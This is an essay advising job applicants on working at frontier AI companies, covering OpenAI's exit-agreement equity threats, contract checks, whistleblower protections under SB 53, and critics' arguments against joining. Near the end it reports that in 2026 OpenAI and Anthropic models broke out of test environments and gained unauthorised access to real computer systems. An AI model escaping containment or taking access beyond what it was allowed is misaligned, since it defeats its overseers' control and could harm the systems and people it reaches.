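Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement that he had not known about the provision and should have. Within days Vox obtained leaked documents containing the equity terms, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed them. Altman may have signed without reading the clause, but his signature makes it harder to excuse his not knowing about it.

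OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is limited reassurance, because it had no need to if the threat kept everyone quiet. The threat also makes it hard to interpret the silence of people who left before May 2024. Raemon pointed out that an earlier group of safety researchers had left without much public criticism, which was weak evidence that they were satisfied if they had signed such agreements.

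On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also released most of them from the ban on criticising the company and promised to remove the ban from its exit papers. It did not release people whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them. 80,000 Hours still thinks that a frontier AI company could pressure former employees in other ways.

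### What to read before signing

OpenAI's employees saw the worst terms as they were leaving, when they already had a lot to lose. An applicant has more bargaining power before accepting the offer and should ask for every document then, including those the company normally produces only when someone leaves.

| Document | What to check |
|---|---|
| Employment contract and confidentiality agreement | Does it protect only trade secrets, or does it also forbid criticism? May the employee tell people that the agreement exists? |
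| Equity plan and any document it refers to | Can the company cancel vested equity, buy it back cheaply or stop a former employee from selling it? On what grounds? |
| Standard exit agreement | What does someone lose by refusing to sign? How long do they have to get legal advice? |
| Whistleblowing policy | Who receives a report about the chief executive? Can the employee go to a regulator without telling the company first? |

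If the company won't show the exit agreement, the applicant can ask for a written promise that keeping vested equity will never depend on signing one. Paying an employment lawyer to read the equity plan is worthwhile, since a short offer letter can include the terms of much longer documents just by referring to them.

The vesting schedule matters to anyone who might leave early. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reported that OpenAI was dropping a rule that made new employees wait six months before any of their equity vested. Under the old rule, someone who left after three months because they realised the job was harmful would have left with no equity. The right to sell equity matters later. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still has a financial stake in a frontier AI company.

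### Whistleblowing policies and the law

A whistleblowing policy should explain how an employee can report a danger and how the company will protect them from retaliation. When the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its policy in full. The institute's 2026 index is useful for checking a particular company because its governance grades are based mostly on whistleblowing. Applicants can ask to read any policy that is not public, since they cannot otherwise judge whether to trust it.

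In June 2024 a group of current and former employees from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the lack of protection for whistleblowers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that they accused OpenAI of using hardball tactics to stop workers from voicing concerns. Their letter also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection mostly covers reports of illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

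California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a person inside the company with the power to investigate. The company cannot remove this right by contract. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

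SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include many people in safety roles, but probably not a designer or a salesperson, who would have to rely on California's general protection for people who report suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist, so a ban on public criticism can still matter even if the contract respects the right to contact the authorities. SB 53 is a Californian law, so someone joining Google DeepMind in London should ask a British lawyer about their protections.

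## Critics who say the questions cannot protect you

An applicant can get good answers to every question about the company, the job and the contract, and still make a mistake by joining. Some critics think the job will change how the applicant judges those answers. Others think that safety research at a frontier AI company does harm even if the team is sincere, or that comparing companies is pointless because none of them would stop in time.

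### Joining may change the person who asked

Holly Elmore founded Pause AI US, a nonprofit that campaigns for a pause in AI development. In April 2025 she told people at frontier AI companies to quit, whether they had joined because they trusted the company or because they hoped to influence it. She accepts that placing safety-minded people at OpenAI once seemed sensible, when the companies were small enough for them to shape the culture. But she argues that after ChatGPT, the companies had a very valuable product, duties to investors and a race to win, so one new hire among a thousand could no longer change their direction. She thinks the company now influences the employee instead.

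Elmore thinks the worst effect is that people stay silent. Some employees have signed confidentiality agreements. Other people hope to work at one of the companies, or have friends there and assume those friends must be right. She thinks they would all do more good by speaking out and adding to the pressure for regulation.

People who replied to Elmore pointed out that employees can study the strongest models, learn from the best researchers and warn governments about what they see. One also argued that having worked at a frontier AI company gives people real expertise and makes the public more likely to listen to them. He thought a Google DeepMind paper on safety, for example, would have had much less effect if an unaffiliated group had written it. Elmore considers such papers toothless and assumes they don't guide Google's strategy.

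A resignation in September 2026 supports parts of both positions. Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote on leaving that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed him, so fear of losing access doesn't silence everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees' concern increases with seniority.

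Coxon's posts also reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention that grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Someone who had never worked in the industry would probably have struggled to get as much attention. But Elmore could reply that people listened because Coxon quit, and that Coxon had first spent three years helping the companies train models.

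If Marks is right about senior staff, working at Anthropic doesn't usually persuade people that AI is safe, but it may make them more willing to build it anyway. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as understanding the risks but "locked in a race to get there first". The senior staff may also have been the most worried when they joined. Either way, still believing in the danger after a year doesn't prove that a new employee hasn't changed.

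Elmore's argument would be weaker if employees often opposed particular decisions in public and kept their influence, and stronger if outspoken people went quiet after joining while similar people elsewhere did not. An applicant can ask for the name of someone who publicly criticised a company decision and find out what that person works on now.

### Safeguards and conditions for leaving

80,000 Hours takes this objection seriously. In 2023, some experts told the organization that people should always assume their workplace affects them psychologically. A new employee could come to care less about safety because their colleagues do, without hearing any argument they would have accepted before joining.

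The main safeguard 80,000 Hours recommends is close contact with people outside the company who also want to reduce catastrophic risk. It warns against talking only to people whose incomes depend on the company's success, and suggests that researchers spend some of their working time with a safety group elsewhere. It also tells employees to keep asking themselves whether they could leave, and to avoid decisions that would make leaving harder. In 2023 it suggested having 6 to 12 months of savings, which would also make it easier to leave.

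The 2023 version also lists people who should probably not apply: those who can't follow tight security practices, aren't financially or psychologically prepared to leave, or are more sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. The last group may be the least able to recognise themselves. One commenter in Elmore's thread suspected that almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. A former colleague who has seen the applicant disagree with a boss would be a better judge.

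The same commenter proposed that people who join should publicly commit to "yellow lines", which would make them seriously consider leaving, and "red lines", which would make them leave. Neither the commenter nor the charity gives examples, so these are only illustrations:

- **Reconsider** if, over any six months, more than half of the employee's working time goes on tasks whose main purpose is to improve a product.
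- **Reconsider** if, within a year, the employee wants to criticise a company decision in public three times and keeps quiet each time.
- **Leave within three months** if the company releases a model without a safeguard that its safety framework required on the day the employee joined.

The date in the last condition matters because companies rewrite their frameworks, so the employee should save a copy. Friends outside the company can often check that condition from public documents. Checking the other two conditions depends on the employee keeping an honest diary.

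These safeguards don't stop the money from being a reason to stay. 80,000 Hours says that some employees stay longer than they think they should because the pay is so high and the company rewards them for staying. Savings help only if spending doesn't rise with the salary. Savings of $60,000 last a year at $5,000 a month but only four months at $15,000. Coxon gave up his equity to leave, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). It would have vested two months later, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Few people would find it easy to leave so close to vesting, but an employee can decide in advance never to delay leaving because a vesting date is near.

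Money may not be the strongest pressure. An Anthropic employee who holds equity wrote in an online discussion that the equity hardly affected his judgement, but that his social environment, his stable, high-status job and his wish not to hurt people's feelings did. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both may be right, in which case savings deal with only part of the problem.

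Savings and outside friends also make it easier to leave than to stay and object. In the comments on the charity's 2024 review, one person described reporting a bullying manager at News Corporation when he was 23. The company investigated and fired her, but he called it the hardest thing he had ever done and quit as soon as it was over. Another had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute at a software company. He won, but HR then called him into intimidating meetings over trivial comments, and he was told there was no budget to promote him. He couldn't prove that this was retaliation, but he kept quiet after that. Neither man worked at an AI company, and two stories can't show how often this happens. But both suffered despite winning their disputes, which is relevant to an applicant who hopes to improve a company from inside.

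### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith knew most of these objections well when he wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in November 2025. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, where he studied how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. At Anthropic he would help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave.

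He thought this technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He thought neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any of these companies try.

He joined anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help, and because he expected to learn a lot from seeing frontier development up close. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world overall, since it was unusually likely to do useful things that only a frontier AI company can do, such as credibly sharing evidence of danger. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, and wary of counting on Anthropic to do such things at great commercial cost. But he didn't think the decision depended entirely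 on Anthropic's overall effect, because a person can do good work at an organisation that does harm overall.

Carlsmith also conceded an important argument against this particular job: the greatest danger may come from models that ignore their instructions, and writing better instructions does little about that. He still thought the work worth trying, partly because even an obedient model could cause a disaster if its instructions were bad.

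He took several precautions against bias. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval for anything he wrote about his work there, but could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He would treat losing the ability to write as a strong reason to leave. He also planned to stay in touch with people who held different views, and to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he quit or his Anthropic shares lost value.

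A commenter asked Carlsmith why he would take shares in Anthropic when his work might lead him to conclude that the company should stop training or releasing a model. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he would accept the shares for now and might give them up later. He wanted to be able to donate, but he also mentioned his own security and the possibility of having children.

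Elmore called Carlsmith a "sellout" and his essay "grade A cope", which judges his motives but doesn't identify which of his arguments is wrong. Another critic said, more specifically, that he should have worked for an international treaty to restrain the companies. Carlsmith had discussed working on restraint from outside the companies. He answered that the world also needs progress in making AI safe, and that people inside can support restraint too, for example by sharing evidence of danger.

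The bigger gap in his public reasoning is that he chose not to explain how he compared the job with his other options. He also said he wasn't confident that Anthropic was the best place for him. That comparison matters because 80,000 Hours thinks some jobs outside the companies could be as good or better for reducing risk. The charity recommends his essay as further reading, but the essay won't help applicants make that comparison.

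Carlsmith's agreement about writing is well worth copying. He published at least three more pieces on AI by the end of January 2026, so the move didn't stop him from writing. But those pieces were about how AI systems should reason and what should motivate them, so they are weak evidence of whether he would feel free to criticise Anthropic. His conditions for leaving are a less useful model. He thought Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race, but he didn't say how anyone would know when.

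### Safety research may do more harm than good

The second objection applies even to someone whose judgement never changes. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt, 2024) argues that safety researchers can't catch up with the engineers who keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. The safety researchers' methods for inspecting and controlling models help the company sell products, and their findings about dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for new ones. Competition can lead managers to move them to work they never signed up for. Their presence also makes the company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

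Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that the charity did not think technical safety research at these companies was harmful overall. He mostly referred Remmelt to its career review. Remmelt complained that the charity's staff stated their disagreement without engaging with his reasons.

Another commenter asked whether the companies would be safer with nobody working on safety. Even a researcher with no power can track what the company is doing, persuade colleagues over lunch to take the danger more seriously, and leave a written record of warnings that managers ignored. Remmelt called whistleblowing the crux. He would have some hope that employees' presence was good overall if they actually exposed specific practices, such as inadequate testing or copying people's data without permission. Hubinger's and Marks's statements about extinction only partly meet that condition.

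In another reply, one of Remmelt's critics put annual investment in AI at over $600 billion and spending on AI safety at under $0.2 billion. If those figures are roughly right, one more researcher adds about 3,000 times as much to safety, proportionally, as they would to capabilities. But this comparison assumes that all research is equally productive, when a single safety technique, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, may speed up the whole AI field.

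Neither side can settle the question for safety research in general, but an applicant can investigate one team and could start with its last five papers. It counts in the team's favour if outside researchers or rival companies used the results to make models safer, or if a finding delayed a release. If the main users were the company's own product teams, or if the company cites the research mostly when it argues against regulation, Remmelt's objection probably applies.

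### Every company may fail the test that matters

When software engineers ask Joe Rogero whether they should work at a frontier AI company, his answer is always no. In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), he argues that asking which company has the best safety plan is a mistake because all the plans are terrible. He thinks the test that matters is whether a company can notice that its safety efforts are failing and will then stop scaling until it understands its models better, and he writes that every major lab "fails it miserably."

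Rogero's first main premise is that making a superintelligence safe takes far more work than building one, yet the companies spend most of their resources on building it. His second is that commercial pressure prevents any of them from stopping for long, even if its own researchers ask it to. He doubts that an insider could make up for this by raising the alarm, because companies can reserve the most important information for senior staff, an employee may get only one chance to blow the whistle, and there may never be a single piece of evidence clear enough to persuade outsiders. He published the piece through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that he also recommends as an employer, so he has an interest in the answer too.

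The best reply in the discussion is that a company can fail Rogero's test and still succeed. If it had even a 20% chance of making superintelligence safe, a researcher who raised that to 20.01% would do enormous good. Another commenter answered that the researcher must weigh that good against any harm from speeding up the company, which leaves everyone else less time. The numbers are invented, but the two sides differ over the company's chance of success. Someone who thinks it is close to zero should agree with Rogero, but a substantial chance would be a reason to compare companies and jobs.

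A second reply is that someone inside the company has to apply safety research to the models, wherever it comes from. Rogero thinks ordinary engineers could do this if outsiders gave them a complete method. That may be true, but nobody has a complete method, and researchers still testing partial ones benefit from working with the strongest models.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Nolan writes that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, whereas Huamani mentions only a pause in some evaluations. Both companies therefore noticed a failure and paused some of their work. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Its pause fell far short of stopping until it understood its models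 better, which supports Rogero's view of commercial pressure.

A company would provide a real counterexample to Rogero's objection if it halted its next model while rivals continued, stated in advance what it needed to learn before restarting, and didn't restart until it had learned it. An applicant can ask OpenAI or Anthropic exactly what it paused in 2026, for how long, who decided to resume, and what they had learned by then. If the company resumed because it had found and fixed the cause of the problem, that counts somewhat against Rogero. If nobody can say what changed, his objection is a good reason to decline the offer, at least if the job's value depends on the company's willingness to stop.
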